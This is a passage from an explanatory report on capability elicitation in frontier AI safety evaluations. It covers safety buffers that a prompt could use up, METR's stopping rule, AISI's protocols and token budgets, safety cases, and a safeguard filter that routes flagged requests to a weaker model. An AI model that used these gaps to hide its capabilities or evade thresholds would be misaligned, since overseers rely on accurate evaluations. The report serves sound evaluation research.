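They also describe how developers set margins. A developer picks a buffer, either in months or in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better methods), and a test result that signals the model is one buffer away from a dangerous threshold. Davidson and colleagues' figures show how a prompt could use up this margin. If a developer chose a fourfold buffer in effective compute, a prompting method equivalent to a ninefold increase would carry the model past the buffer with no further training.

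METR (2024) proposes a stopping rule. The evaluator improves prompts, tools and training on a development set of tasks, and sorts the remaining failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task, such as a bug, a refusal or an answer in the wrong format. The evaluator fixes all of them, including those that appear in the final test.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a technical idea. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the development set and leaves any that appear in the final test.
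- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. The evaluator may treat them either way.

Evaluators can stop working on the development set when they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all other major types of failure, or when they have dealt with the five biggest types and found new ones appearing in their place. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically. METR would like another team to check this later by trying to find one.

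The rule gives sensible but debatable answers for cases from earlier sections. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up on a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle with most of its token allowance left, METR's list would class that as a spurious failure. DeepSeek-R1's failure to find the SwapPairs rule would count as real, since METR includes the lack of a task-specific hint in that group. Yet R1 scored 75 per cent with that hint. The failure was therefore real if the question is whether R1 can work out an unknown cipher, but the low score was badly misleading if the question is whether R1 can help someone who already knows the cipher.

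METR calls the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested them in a full evaluation. It lists warning signs that apply equally to cipher tests. Failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, success on very hard ones suggests lucky guesses, and a much better score on the development set than on the final set suggests overfitting.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, is a checklist for its own staff. The steps include running a baseline and a pilot study, choosing a type of analysis, and trying every prompting technique that could help, including chain of thought. Researchers report both failures and successes so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. AISI also uses the experiments to model attackers of different skill, since a novice won't write the same prompts as an expert.

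By mid-2026 AISI had shifted its attention towards budgets. It said in *More compute, more capability* that it now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a minimum informative one by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks when it gets more tokens. This stopping rule depends on how performance changes with tokens, not on the evaluator's effort. It covers only tokens, so a model whose performance has levelled off may still improve with a better prompt or a new tool.

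Elicitation also has to withstand outside scrutiny. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) outlines one for the claim that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. Under this template, developers should document their elicitation and give the transcripts to independent reviewers. The paper recommends supervised fine-tuning as a check and treats cautious thresholds as protection against what the testers missed.

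System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks, now give some of these details. In June 2026 Anthropic released one card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the card, the card's coding scores are averages over five trials at the highest effort setting unless otherwise noted. Averaging avoids the bias of picking the best trial. Competitors' scores come from their own publications, however, so the models in one table did not all have the same budget or prompts.

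### What ordinary users get

Heavy elicitation can mislead in the opposite direction. Most people type one question, use the default settings and accept the first reply, rather than write nine exemplars, compare ten prompts or use 50 million tokens on a task. The best score after weeks of tuning is therefore a poor measure of whether a chatbot will answer customers correctly. The NAAIMES guide recommends that evaluators match the conditions of real use as far as is practical.

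Safeguards widen the difference. Fable 5, the public version, is restricted in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while only selected partners can use Mythos 5 with those restrictions lifted. *Behold Mythos!* explains that when a filter flags a request to Fable 5, the software either refuses it or passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Digital Applied reports that this happened in 20.9 per cent of Fable's trials on Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark. Fable 5's score therefore reflects the performance customers get with the safeguards in place, while Mythos 5's shows what the underlying model can do.

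Elicitation can also inflate the estimate of a model's ability. METR lets evaluators count a failed run as a success if they judge the failure to be spurious, but warns that a wrong judgement would make the estimate too high.

Nonetheless, the typical user's score is a poor guide to risk, because harm can come from the most skilled and persistent users. That score also changes over time. AISI points out that large budgets become affordable as token prices fall, and developers build good prompting into their products, as they did when chat models began to write out their steps unasked.

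Both kinds of score are worth reporting, along with the conditions under which each was measured. NAAIMES makes a related distinction between holding prompts constant to test how a particular prompt performs and adapting them to each model to test what the model can do. It recommends the same scoring rules in both cases.
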